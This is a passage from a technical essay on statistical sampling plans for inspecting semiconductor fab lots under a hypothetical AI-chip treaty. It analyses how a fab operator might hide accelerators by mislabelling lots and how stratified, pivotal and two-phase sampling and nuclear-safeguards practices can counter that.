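Fab inspectors could copy the grading but should avoid the fixed percentages. The sample needed to detect a 3% defect rate hardly grows with the number of items, so inspectors may miss many more defects in a large stratum than in a small one. If ten of 1,000 lots are mislabelled, inspectors who open 94 have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 lots, the Los Alamos table requires only 98 inspections, which would give a 9% chance of finding any of the same ten. Setting the goal quantity in computing power avoids this problem, because ten lots of accelerators are equally useful whether they come from a small fab or a large one.

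### Extra checks where cheating seems likelier

For the second reason, the most developed method is stratified compliance sampling. Statisticians at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) designed it mainly to check buildings for contamination. A team divides the surfaces into equal grid cells and swabs some of them. If every swab is clean, the team wants to be confident that no more than t of the unsampled cells are contaminated. The method also works for separate items, so inspectors could sample a fab's lots instead of cells.

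The team first gives each stratum a relative risk, ρᵢ. The riskiest stratum has ρᵢ = 1, and a stratum whose cells are a quarter as likely to be contaminated has ρᵢ = 0.25. The team also states what share of the riskiest stratum it expects to be contaminated, which PNNL calls P_J. The method represents the team's belief about the true share, θ, before sampling with a prior, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and (1 − P_J)/P_J, which has a mean of P_J. A cell in stratum i is contaminated with probability ρᵢθ.

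The number of samples in each stratum is:

nᵢ = ξ(α × Nᵢ/N + (1 − α)ρᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of cells in the stratum and N is the total. The team chooses α. If α = 1, each stratum gets samples in proportion to its size, and if α = 0, in proportion to its risk. ξ scales all the sample sizes together, and PNNL's software then finds the value of ξ that gives the required confidence.

In PNNL's example, three strata of almost equal size have relative risks of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the team needs the fewest samples when α = 0. PNNL warns that this works only if the team chose the relative risks correctly. It also advises keeping t the same, instead of the percentage of clean cells, when comparing plans for areas of different sizes. Otherwise the larger area may seem to need fewer samples, much as in the Los Alamos table.

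Suppose inspectors at the fab with 200 leading-edge lots and 800 older ones think an older lot is a quarter as likely to be mislabelled as a leading-edge one. With 100 inspections and α = 0, they would open 80 leading-edge lots and 20 older ones. The size of the strata doesn't affect this split, so they would inspect 40% of the leading-edge lots but only 2.5% of the older ones. With α = 0.5, they would open 53 leading-edge lots and 47 older ones.

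The method treats clean results in one stratum as evidence that the others are clean too. Suppose inspectors expect 1% of the leading-edge lots to be mislabelled. If they open 80 and all are clean, the expected rate falls to about 0.6%. The method then lowers the expected rate for the older lots in the same proportion, even if nobody has opened one. This makes sense for contamination that spreads from a known source. But an operator who expected inspectors to concentrate on the leading-edge line would keep that line clean and cheat on the older one, so the 80 clean lots would be misleading.

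### What stops the operator from moving

An operator who knows the risk scores can hide accelerators in the lowest-scoring strata. In the plan with 80 and 20 inspections, an operator who mislabelled ten leading-edge lots would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. Mislabelling 40 older lots with the same total computing power would raise that chance to 35%.

Extra sampling based on gain is less vulnerable to this, because the equalising rule already allows for the extra lots an operator needs in a low-value stratum. If inspectors base the sampling fractions on suspicion, an operator can sometimes move hidden production to another stratum without giving anything up, for example by putting the same lots under the name of a customer with no risk markers.

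Inspectors can limit the damage by setting a minimum sampling fraction for every stratum, whatever its risk score. Using the same percentage everywhere would protect the strata unevenly. With a 5% minimum, inspectors would have only a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten leading-edge lots, but an 87% chance of finding at least one of 40 older lots. It is better to choose a minimum detection probability and calculate each stratum's fraction from the value of its lots.

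Suppose inspectors want at least an 80% chance of detection wherever the operator hides the whole goal quantity. They would need to open 30 leading-edge lots and 32 older ones, leaving 38 of their 100 inspections. If they suspect the leading-edge line and use all 38 there, their chance of detection is 98.6% if the operator cheats on that line and 81.3% if the operator cheats on the older one. If they instead divide all 100 inspections by the equalising rule, their chance is at least 93.7% in either case. Acting on the suspicion gives a higher average chance of detection only if they are more than about 70% sure that the operator would cheat on the leading-edge line.

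They could rarely be that sure about an operator who knew where the extra inspections were going. They could publish the minimum fractions and keep the rest of the plan secret, but an operator who has watched several visits may guess the rest. Suspicion is a better guide when the cheat can't easily move to another stratum. For example, a front company that deceives an honest fab can't put its lots under another customer's name without the fab's help.

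## Comparing allocations on one illustrative fab

Suppose a fab declares 10,000 lots in a year as products other than AI accelerators, and inspectors have time to open 600 of them. They want to catch an operator who has hidden 20 leading-edge lots' worth of accelerators. Dividing the inspections by the equal-detection rule from nuclear safeguards gives them about a 98% chance. Opening the same fraction of every stratum gives them 71%, and Neyman allocation for counting working chips gives them 43%.

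The fab is invented, and its lots fall into four strata by process flow.

| Stratum | Lots | Value per lot | Value of all lots | Hidden lots needed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm class | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 7 nm class | 2,000 | 0.4 | 800 | 50 |
| 16 nm class | 3,000 | 0.1 | 300 | 200 |
| 28 nm and older | 3,000 | 0.01 | 30 | 2,000 |

The values per lot are illustrative. The operator may lie about which product a lot contains but not about its process flow, so every lot is in the right stratum. Inspectors always recognise accelerators in a lot they open. The operator knows how many lots the inspectors will open in each stratum, but not which ones, and hides the accelerators where they are least likely to be found.

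### Five ways to divide 600 inspections

The table gives the exact detection probability for each of five plans when the operator makes its best choice, which may be a mixture of strata.

| Plan | 3–5 nm | 7 nm | 16 nm | 28 nm and older | Operator's best choice | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 120 | 120 | 180 | 180 | 3–5 nm | 71.2% |
| Neyman, for working dies | 55 | 55 | 163 | 327 | 3–5 nm | 42.9% |
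| Everything in the top stratum | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 nm | 0% |
| Neyman, for hidden accelerators | 383 | 153 | 58 | 6 | Mostly 7 nm and 16 nm | 98.1% |
| Equal detection | 374 | 159 | 61 | 6 | A mixture of all four | 98.4% |

Under proportional allocation, inspectors open 6% of every stratum. The operator needs only 20 lots in the 3–5 nm class, and there is a 29% chance that inspectors open none of them. If the operator used 7 nm lots instead, it would need 50, and inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. To have a 98.4% chance of finding at least one of the 20 lots in the 3–5 nm class while still opening the same fraction of every stratum, inspectors would have to open 18.7% of everything, or 1,870 lots, which is more than three times as many as they have time for.

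Election auditors face the same problem when they choose which precincts to recount by hand in case someone has altered the electronic totals. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, uses data from an Ohio congressional district with 640 precincts, the largest of which had 12 times as many voters as the smallest. It assumes a 1% margin of victory and a cheat who changes at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct. If the precincts were all the same size, the cheat would have to alter 16 of them, and recounting 93 at random would give a 92% chance of catching at least one. Because real precincts differ in size, the cheat can get enough votes from the seven largest, which cuts the chance to 67%. Auditors who chose precincts with equal probability would need to recount 193 to get back to 92%, but about 93 would be enough if they favoured large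 precincts.

The second plan uses Neyman allocation to estimate how many working dies the fab has made. It assumes that a lot's average number of working dies per wafer has a standard deviation of 5 in each of the two newest strata, 10 in the 16 nm class and 20 in the oldest, where the dies are small and each wafer holds many. The variance of the estimated total is about a quarter lower than under proportional allocation. But the plan puts 490 of the 600 inspections into the two oldest strata, which hold about a tenth of the value, and a lot from the oldest stratum is four times as likely to be inspected as a leading-edge one. Rivest's *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* (2007) proves that, for a fixed average number of inspections and if auditors choose each unit independently, there is always a best plan in which a more valuable unit is at least as likely to be checked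 as a less valuable one.

Putting all 600 inspections in the top stratum would give inspectors a 99.9% chance of catching an operator who cheated there. An operator who knows the plan would mislabel 50 lots from the 7 nm class instead and face no risk of being caught.

The two plans that weight lots by value are much better. Neyman allocation for hidden accelerators makes each stratum's sample proportional to its total value. The top stratum holds 2,000 of the fab's 3,130 units of value, so it gets 64% of the inspections. For equal detection, inspectors find the β for which Nₕ(1 − β^(vₕ/M)) adds up to 600 over the four strata. That β is 1.6%, and it gives the sample sizes in the bottom row.

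The two plans nearly agree because 1 − β^(vₕ/M) is almost proportional to vₕ when a single lot is a small part of the goal quantity. With β at 1.6%, strict proportionality would mean opening 20.7% of the leading-edge lots, while the exact formula gives 18.7%. In the oldest stratum the two fractions are almost equal. Neyman allocation therefore assigns slightly too many inspections to the most valuable lots, and the equal-detection rule moves nine of those inspections to the 7 nm and 16 nm classes.

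### What happens if the values are wrong?

Suppose a 7 nm lot is really worth 0.8 of a leading-edge lot, perhaps because a designer has found a better layout. The operator then needs 25 of them instead of 50. Inspectors who planned for 0.4 still open 159 of the 2,000 lots, and their chance of detection falls from 98.4% to 87.6%.

If a lot is worth k times what inspectors assumed, the operator needs only 1/k as many lots, and the chance that inspectors miss all of them rises from β to about β^(1/k). For example, if a lot is worth twice what they assumed, a 1.6% chance of missing everything rises to its square root, about 13%.

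A wrong estimate matters most in the oldest stratum, because it gets only six inspections. The previous section's rough figure for a 28 nm lot was 0.05, five times the value used here. If 0.05 is right, the operator needs 400 old lots instead of 2,000, and inspectors have only a 58% chance of opening one of them.

Inspectors could plan for higher values as a precaution. The table compares the original plan with three cautious ones, all using the equal-detection rule and 600 inspections.

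| Values used in the plan | Inspections, newest to oldest stratum | Detection if the original values are right | If a 7 nm lot is worth 0.8 | If a 28 nm lot is worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 374, 159, 61, 6 | 98.4% | 87.6% | 57.7% |
| 7 nm at 0.8 | 301, 245, 49, 5 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 51.1% |
| 28 nm at 0.05 | 359, 152, 59, 30 | 98.1% | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| Both | 292, 237, 47, 24 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

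Undervaluing a stratum can do much more harm than overvaluing it. The operator can put everything in an undervalued stratum, whereas the extra inspections for an overvalued one come from several other strata that each lose only a few. Raising the oldest stratum from six inspections to 30 lowers the worst case by only 0.3 percentage points if the original value was right, and prevents a drop of 40 points if it was too low. Inspectors who are unsure of a value should therefore plan with a figure near the top of its plausible range, especially in large strata that would otherwise get very few visits.

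Election auditors know how many voters each precinct has, so they need less of this caution. They still have to guess what share of a precinct's votes a cheat would dare to change.

### How many strata are enough?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. If inspectors don't divide the fab's lots into strata, they have a 71% chance of detection. With two strata, one for everything at 7 nm or newer and one for the rest, they can reach about 94% by opening 517 newer lots and 83 older ones. Separating the 3–5 nm class from the 7 nm class raises that to 97.7%, and separating 16 nm from the oldest lots raises it to 98.4%.

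Each of these divisions separates lots that differ in value. Once the lots in a stratum have about the same value, dividing the stratum again by customer or scanner helps only if the operator has concentrated the hidden lots among certain customers or scanners.

Inspectors might still want that help, and they might want to be sure they cover many different products and customers. But the groups quickly become too small for the number of inspections.

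### Five hundred cells and too few inspections

Rounding causes a small problem even with four strata. For working dies, Neyman's formula gives 54.5, 54.5, 163.6 and 327.3 inspections, and rounding each to the nearest whole number gives a total of 601, which is one too many. Wright's exact method removes the extra inspection from the 16 nm class, though removing it from the 3–5 nm class would be almost as good. According to *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020), his method is equivalent to the one the United States uses to divide seats in Congress among the states.

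The problem is much worse with hundreds of groups. Suppose inspectors divide the four strata by product, customer and scanner into 500 cells of 20 lots each. The 374 inspections for the top stratum are then spread over 100 cells, and the 61 for the 16 nm class over 150.

| Stratum | Cells | Inspections owed to each cell | Rounded | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm class | 100 | 3.74 | 4 | 400 |
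| 7 nm class | 100 | 1.59 | 2 | 200 |
| 16 nm class | 150 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 nm and older | 150 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The total is still exactly 600, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Inspectors would never open a lot from the two older strata. An operator who knew the rule could hide 200 lots of accelerators in the 16 nm class, and rounding alone would have cut the chance of detecting them from 98.4% to zero.

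The usual minimum of one sample per stratum would not solve the problem, because inspecting each cell once would use 500 of the 600 inspections. If inspectors gave the other 100 to the leading-edge cells, they would open two lots in each of those cells and one in every other cell. An operator who put one mislabelled lot in each of 20 leading-edge cells would then have a 12% chance of escaping detection, compared with 1.6% under the plan with four strata. Inspecting every cell would use 300 inspections on older lots that need only 67.

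### Rounding at random

Inspectors can keep the fractional allocations on average by rounding each one up or down at random. A 16 nm cell allocated 0.41 inspections gets one with a probability of 41% and otherwise none. A leading-edge cell allocated 3.74 gets three, plus a fourth with a probability of 74%. Every lot then has the same chance of inspection as in the plan with four strata, and the operator can't tell in advance which cells inspectors will skip.

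The guarantee of about 98.4% holds if inspectors make a separate random draw for each cell, though the total number of inspections would vary a little, usually between about 580 and 620. If they instead made a single draw for the whole 16 nm class, they would open a lot in each of the 150 cells with a probability of 41% and open none otherwise. Each lot would still have the usual 2% chance of inspection, but the operator would escape detection at least 59% of the time.

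If they have time for exactly 600, they need draws that depend on each other in a harmless way. Statisticians call the condition negative association. Roughly, it means that choosing some lots makes it less likely, or at least no more likely, that the sample also includes others. *Online Dependent Rounding Schemes for Bipartite Matchings, with Applications* (2023) gives the consequence that matters here:

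chance of missing every hidden lot ≤ product of the chances of missing each one

If each lot's chance of escaping inspection is β^(v/M), where v is the lot's value, the product of these chances is at most β for any set of lots that adds up to the goal quantity M. The equal-detection guarantee therefore also applies to a sample of fixed size. *Sharp exponential inequalities in survey sampling* (2016) lists Rao–Sampford, Pareto and Srinivasan sampling as fixed-size methods that satisfy the condition.

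Another fixed-size method comes from research on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members of the public by lot. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, wanted to divide the population into many small groups without changing anyone's chance of selection. Their method, block rounding, lines up the population group by group and cuts the line into equal blocks, one for each seat. If a block lies within one group, that group gets the seat. If it straddles two groups, a random draw gives the seat to one of them, with probabilities equal to their shares of the block.

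They proved that fine stratification with this method can do very little harm. Suppose some people share a hidden characteristic, such as an opinion on the assembly's topic. With n people and k seats, the variance in how many people with that characteristic are chosen is at most (n − 1)/(n − k) times as large as under simple random sampling. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members, the factor was about 1.00003. In the fab's 7 nm class, the hidden characteristic is that a lot contains accelerators. With 159 inspections among 2,000 lots, the factor would be 1.09, so dividing the class into 100 cells could increase the variance in the number of mislabelled lots sampled by at most about 9%.

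### Merging cells that are too small

The proof requires every group to be allocated at least one inspection, but each cell in the two older strata is allocated less than one. Inspectors could merge these cells into groups that meet the requirement. Three 16 nm cells are together allocated 1.22 inspections, so that stratum's 150 cells would become 50 groups of 60 lots. The oldest stratum needs 25 cells per group, which would leave six groups of 500 lots. The 200 cells in the newer strata could stay separate.

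Inspectors should merge only cells whose lots have about the same value. If they merged a leading-edge cell with a 16 nm cell to get a large enough cell, they would have to open lots from both at the leading-edge rate or under-sample the leading-edge lots. Merging two customers on the same process flow avoids this problem, but inspectors may then open no lots from one of them.

Inspectors choose which customers to merge partly by judging where an operator might concentrate hidden lots. Combining three new customers into one group would keep some extra attention on new customers. If each new customer were merged with a large established one instead, most of the inspections would probably go to the established customers.

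### Drawing from a sorted list

Inspectors can avoid most of these decisions by using the same information to sort the lots instead of dividing them into cells. They sort all 10,000 lots by process flow, then by product, scanner and customer, and give each lot a chance of selection proportional to its value. With 600 inspections and a total value of 3,130 units, that chance is 19.2% for a leading-edge lot, 7.7% for a 7 nm lot, 1.9% for a 16 nm lot and 0.19% for one of the oldest lots.

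Inspectors list the lots by product and customer and add up their chances of selection, which total 600. More valuable lots have a higher chance. Inspectors go down the list and select about one lot each time the running total rises by one, which works out to about one in five leading-edge lots, one in 13 from the 7 nm class, one in 52 from the 16 nm class and one in 522 of the oldest.

The simplest way to select the lots is systematic sampling, in which inspectors pick a random starting point and then move along the list in steps of exactly one unit. This would be dangerous here because the starting point determines every lot selected. If the operator could place 20 mislabelled leading-edge lots at the same point in their respective units, inspectors would find either all of them or none, with only about a 20% chance of detection.

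Ordered pivotal sampling avoids this by making a new random choice at every lot. *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling* (Chauvet, 2012) describes the method as a series of fights between lots. The first two leading-edge lots each have a selection chance of 0.192. One is eliminated at random, and the other takes on their combined chance of 0.383. That lot is then compared with the third, with each lot's odds of surviving proportional to its current chance, and so on. After five lots, the survivor has a chance of 0.958. Adding the sixth lot would bring the total to 1.150. Because this exceeds 1, one of the two lots goes into the sample and the other continues with the remaining 0.150. The survivor of the first five is selected 95% of the time. By the end of the list, exactly 600 lots have been selected, and every lot has had its intended chance of selection.

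Chauvet proved that this method gives the same samples, with the same probabilities, as an earlier method by Jean-Claude Deville. Chauvet recommends it for business surveys with strata so fine that the sample sizes are not whole numbers. If a unit has been neither selected nor rejected by the end of one stratum, it carries over to the next, so inspectors would not have to round sample sizes or merge strata.

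Pivotal sampling avoids choosing neighbours on the list, and Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) point out in *A comparison of pivotal sampling and unequal probability sampling with replacement* that it has strong properties of negative dependence. The product rule therefore gives inspectors at least a 97.8% chance of detection in this fab, however the operator arranges the hidden lots. Using selection chances from the equal-detection rule instead of proportional ones would raise that minimum to 98.4%.

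The order of the list can only improve on that minimum. If all 20 mislabelled lots belonged to one customer and were listed consecutively, their strips would total 3.83 in length, and the sample would certainly include at least two of them. If the operator spread the mislabelled lots across products and customers, inspectors would be back near the minimum. Inspectors would lose almost nothing by sorting the list badly, whereas a bad set of cells could leave whole strata without inspections.

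Inspectors could also use the sample to estimate a total, such as the number of working dies in the fab. Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen proved that pivotal sampling always estimates totals more precisely than the same number of independent draws in which a lot can come up twice. The usual formula for the margin of error is biased because many neighbouring lots can never appear in the same sample. Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen give another formula that tends to make the margin too wide rather than too narrow.

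An advantage of independent draws is that anyone can check them. A paper by Aslam, Popa and Rivest recommends them for simple elections. Auditors publish a table of the precincts' cumulative shares of the total, roll four ten-sided dice on video to get a number between 0 and 1, and select the precinct whose range in the table contains that number. They repeat this a fixed number of times and ignore duplicates. In the fab, each draw would have a 20 in 3,130 chance of picking a mislabelled lot, however the operator had divided the lots into strata. After 645 draws, inspectors would have about 598 different lots to open and a 98.4% chance that at least one was mislabelled.

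Four dice would be too few, because they can produce only 10,000 different numbers, and one of the fab's oldest lots has a share of about three in a million. Eight dice would be enough. Inspectors would have to roll them after the operator handed over the final list of lots, so that the operator could not rearrange the list to suit the numbers.

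## When the operator's labels are false

The equal-detection plan for the four-stratum fab gives inspectors a 98% chance of catching 20 hidden leading-edge lots if the operator records every lot under its true process flow. The chance falls to about 4% if the operator records those 20 lots as 28 nm wafers. The plan is circular because inspectors decide how closely to look at a lot by reading the records they came to check.

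### Three ways to hide a lot

An operator can put a lot in the right stratum and lie only about its contents, for example by listing accelerators from a 5 nm flow as phone processors from the same flow. Sampling works well against this because the lot is still as likely to be inspected as the inspectors intended, and anyone who opens it will find the wrong circuits.

The operator can also record the lot in the wrong stratum. An inspector who opened the lot would still notice the mismatch, probably sooner, because the transistors as well as the circuits would differ from the record. But the lot's chance of inspection now depends on the recorded stratum, which inspectors may rarely sample.

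Finally, the operator can leave the lot off the list. No allocation of the sample across strata helps, because inspectors draw the sample from the list. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with whole facilities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In a fab, inspectors would have to rely on exposure counters and monitored exits to find unlisted lots.

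### Twenty leading-edge lots recorded as something older

The table shows the chance of catching the 20 lots under two plans, depending on which stratum the operator records them in. Both plans use 600 inspections, and each stratum keeps the same total number of lots.

| The 20 lots are recorded as | Equal-detection plan | Proportional plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm (true) | 98% | 71% |
| 7 nm | 81% | 71% |
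| 16 nm | 34% | 71% |
| 28 nm or older | 4% | 71% |

Inspectors who use the equal-detection plan open only six of the 3,000 oldest lots, or 0.2%. They therefore have a 99.8% chance of missing each of the 20 lots, and a 0.998^20, or 96%, chance of missing all of them. Under proportional allocation, the operator gains nothing by changing the record. Of these two plans, equal detection gives the better average chance of detection only if inspectors are more than about 71% sure that the operator could not falsify the flow.

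The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the nearest nuclear equivalent "MUF tuners", which are entries such as discards, transfers to waste and corrections to earlier declarations. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the difference between the amount in a plant's books and the amount in its physical inventory. If nobody verifies the tuners, an operator can use them to set MUF to any figure and so conceal a theft.

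Waste is hard to measure, which could help an operator hide material there, but a large false entry would stand out in a small waste stock. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, describe a model uranium fuel plant whose operator can measure the uranium in fuel pellets with a random error of about 0.1%, but the uranium in waste only with an error of nearly 9%. The smaller version of the plant has 250 kg of uranium in its waste stock, and the goal quantity is 2,500 kg, so writing off the whole goal quantity at once would make the stock eleven times as large. A fab's operator could hide 20 lots more easily in the older strata, where they would be less than 1% of 3,000.

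### Where unequal fractions are safe

If an operator can record a lot in either of two strata without inspectors noticing, it will choose the one with the lower sampling fraction. Inspectors should therefore use different fractions for two strata only if they can confirm for themselves which one each lot belongs to. Otherwise, they should use the same fraction for both and assume that any lot in either could have the higher value.

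The next table applies this rule to the four-stratum fab. In each row, the operator can falsify the flow freely within a group of strata but can't move a lot across a confirmed boundary.

| Boundaries that inspectors can confirm | How they divide 600 inspections | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 among all 10,000 lots | 71% |
| 28 nm from 16 nm | 597 among the 7,000 newer lots, 3 among the 3,000 older ones | 83% |
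| 28 nm from 16 nm, and 16 nm from 7 nm | 552 among lots at 7 nm or newer, 44 at 16 nm, 4 at 28 nm or older | 95% |
| All three | 374, 159, 61 and 6, from newest to oldest | 98% |

Most of the benefit comes from the two older boundaries, which are also easier to check. For example, transistors change from flat designs to FinFETs between 28 nm and 16 nm. Even if inspectors could never tell a 7 nm lot from a 5 nm one, they would lose only about four percentage points.

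Some boundaries between strata need checking in only one direction. If the treaty tracks declared accelerators after they leave the fab, inspectors can skip lots labeled as accelerators without first verifying the label, because an operator who moved a hidden lot among them would be declaring it, and it would then be tracked.

### Which labels can inspectors check for themselves?

The labels below run roughly from the hardest to forge to the easiest.

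| Label | What the operator would have to falsify | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | The structure of the transistors and wiring | Measure any sampled die under an electron microscope |
| Scanner group | Scanner logs, and traces of the patterning method on the wafer | Compare the logs with exposure counts and with the die |
| Mask set | The registered layout, or the record of which plates the fab used | Compare the pattern on the wafer with the layout |
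| Product name | An entry in a database | Identify the circuits, or compare the die with one from a product on sale |
| Customer | Orders, invoices and perhaps the customer's own statement | Ask outsiders and follow the shipments |

Commercial laboratories already identify process nodes without the manufacturer's help. When Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone, TechInsights analysed it in about a day. The firm measured the spacing of the gates, fins and lowest metal wires on the processor and concluded that it was a 7 nm-class chip. It also identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* describes a later case in which a Huawei laptop processor was rumoured to come from a new 5 nm process, but TechInsights found that it was 7 nm.

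Inspectors should measure several dimensions, because a single one can mislead. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has a minimum metal pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's 18A products. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) calls this comparison cherry-picked, because N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process. An inspector who measured only metal pitch could put an N+3 lot in the wrong stratum.

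A finished die also carries evidence of the type of scanner that printed it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs an N+3 chip's lithography masks, including the patterning technology for each layer. Inspectors could use similar analysis to test a claim that a lot never went through EUV scanners. But they would have trouble telling which of 19 identical scanners printed a layer. Unless they have their own record of which scanner each lot used, they should sample lots from all 19 at the same rate.

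The mask set ranks lower because a wafer can match its registered layout even if the operator has lied about what the layout does.

Product names are an even less reliable guide to what is inside a package. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls tracing a failed batch of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity. He dissolved the packages of a sample of cards in acid, found many different constructions inside, and suspected that some of the cards came from unauthorised production runs.

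A wafer doesn't reliably show who ordered it, so inspectors can trust a customer label only as far as outside evidence supports it, as Huawei's use of front companies showed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping manifests and the receiving facility's records. According to the paper, these traces need a narrow scope because chips may pass through server builders, distributors and resellers in several countries.

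Shipping papers have exposed a false description before. Syria told the IAEA that some material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A fab's operator could forge its own papers, but would find it harder to change copies held by a carrier or a foreign customs office.

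Process node is therefore the best basis for unequal fractions, and product and customer labels are the worst.

### A quick look at many lots and a full check of a few

Inspectors who can recognise a misplaced lot are still likely to miss it if they open only six lots in the stratum where it is hidden. They could solve this with two-phase sampling, in which they do a quick check on a large sample and a more thorough one on part of it. In a fab, they would use the quick check only to determine whether a lot belongs in its declared stratum, and the full check to identify the circuits. The IAEA calls its own combinations of quick and precise tests nested sampling plans.

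An operator who falsifies the flow needs only 20 leading-edge lots, whichever stratum it records them in. The cheap check therefore has to cover the same fraction of every stratum as the full check covers in the top one. Suppose a cheap check takes a twentieth of the time of a full one, and inspectors have time for 600 full checks. They could divide their time like this:

| Declared stratum | Lots | Full checks | Extra cheap checks | Share of lots checked in some way |
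|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm class | 2,000 | 339 | 0 | 17% |
| 7 nm class | 2,000 | 143 | 196 | 17% |
| 16 nm class | 3,000 | 55 | 453 | 17% |
| 28 nm and older | 3,000 | 5 | 503 | 17% |

The 1,152 quick checks take as long as about 58 full ones, so the plan fits the budget. If both checks are reliable, inspectors have at least about a 97% chance of catching the operator, whether it lies only about the product or about the flow as well. Protecting against false strata lowers that chance by about one percentage point compared with the original plan. Even if a quick check took a fifth of the time of a full one, the best division would still give inspectors about a 94% chance.

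The cheap check can also be fairly crude. Even if it missed one misplaced lot in five, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 leading-edge lots among the 28 nm ones. As with the full check, this assumes that no single disguise fools the check every time.

Huang's infrared method is a possible starting point. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nm, so a digital camera without its infrared filter can photograph circuits through the back of a chip with an exposure of several seconds. The pictures show the size and arrangement of memory blocks and other large features. They can't show individual logic gates on modern chips, let alone the spacing of the fins, so the method can't measure the process node directly.

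Inspectors could instead compare each picture with a reference picture of the declared product, taken from a lot they had already checked in full. At 54 lots per product, the average for TSMC, the 3,000 oldest lots would include about 55 products. Five full checks a year could not cover them all, so inspectors would need to do more at the start. After that, they could reuse the reference pictures for as long as the masks stayed the same.

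Huang developed the method for finished chips whose silicon is thin or polished, and wafers in a fab are more than twice as thick as the 0.3 mm in his calculation. The power lines on the back of TSMC's A16 wafers would probably block the view altogether. But inspectors might not need infrared if they photographed the wafers just after the fab added the first metal layer. The upper wiring would not yet hide the circuits, so an ordinary microscope could photograph them from the front.

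### Fixing the list before drawing the sample

An operator who learned which lots inspectors had chosen could correct the labels on those lots and leave the others false. The operator therefore has to commit to the whole list before inspectors draw the sample, and must not reclassify anything afterwards.

Nuclear plants have a working system for checking an operator's declarations, which Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) describe in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*. The operator enters each day's receipts, production and shipments into a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer, and agrees to hold items on site for a set time. Inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice and compare that day's mailbox entries with what they find. For an enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues considered schemes ranging from six visits a year with a 32-day hold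 to 18 visits with an 11-day hold. They thought 10 to 14 visits a year would suit both sides.

The holding time would need to be longer in a fab if inspectors wanted a high chance of detection. An operator could run all 20 hidden lots together and ship them as soon as the hold ended. If the hold is 14 days and inspectors make 14 visits a year on independent random dates, the chance that at least one visit falls within the hold is:

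1 − (1 − 14/365)^14 = 42%

Even if inspectors opened every lot they found on those visits, they would have only a 42% chance of catching the operator. Boyer and colleagues used a similar formula to show that 13 visits would be enough to meet their target of a 50% chance of catching undeclared enrichment that lasted 19 days.

A better schedule for a fab would be one visit on a random day in each calendar month, with a hold of nine weeks. Consecutive visits would be at most about 61 days apart, so every lot would be on site for at least one. Lots that entered the list halfway through a 75-day route would stay in the fab for another five weeks anyway, so the hold would delay them by only about four weeks. During those weeks, the fab could keep one randomly chosen wafer from each full lot and ship the other 24, although this would still hold back up to 4% of its output.

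Fabs sometimes have to correct their records, so banning all changes would not work. The IAEA's rules require each correction to identify the earlier entry that it replaces. Fab inspectors could add a rule that a correction may raise a lot's sampling fraction but never lower it. If the operator moved a lot from the 5 nm stratum to the 28 nm stratum a week before a visit, inspectors would still sample it at the higher 5 nm rate. They would treat any correction made after they drew the sample as a discrepancy.

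Inspectors also need to know that the lot they are shown is the one they chose. An operator might substitute a correctly labelled lot, perhaps from a neighbouring fab. Nuclear operators could similarly lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice, and the IAEA guards against this "borrowing" by inspecting several plants at about the same time. In a fab, inspectors could photograph the wafers' identification marks when each lot was added to the list, then check the marks again when they opened the lot.

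### When honest fabs make mistakes

Honest fabs sometimes enter the wrong lot number, send a lot to a different scanner because the usual one is down, or repeat a step without recording it properly. Suppose 0.5% of lots have such an error. Inspectors who fully checked 600 lots a year would expect to find three errors, and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they treated every mismatch as proof of cheating, they would accuse an honest fab almost every year.

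Setting an acceptable error rate would be worse. A rate of 0.5% would allow for 50 honest errors among the example fab's 10,000 lots, so an operator could hide 20 accelerator lots and stay well within the limit. Inspectors need an explanation for each mismatch, and if a lot holds the wrong chips, that explanation must be harmless.

In nuclear safeguards, detecting a defect is separate from accusing the operator. Under the IAEA's 1982 manual, a single defect in the sample counts as detection, but inspectors then decide how to respond. They might check the whole stratum, let the plant improve its records before another inspection, or estimate how much the error affects the plant's accounts. Stewart and Schneider, in *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, similarly treat statistical evidence as a reason to investigate whether someone has diverted material or tried to conceal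 it.

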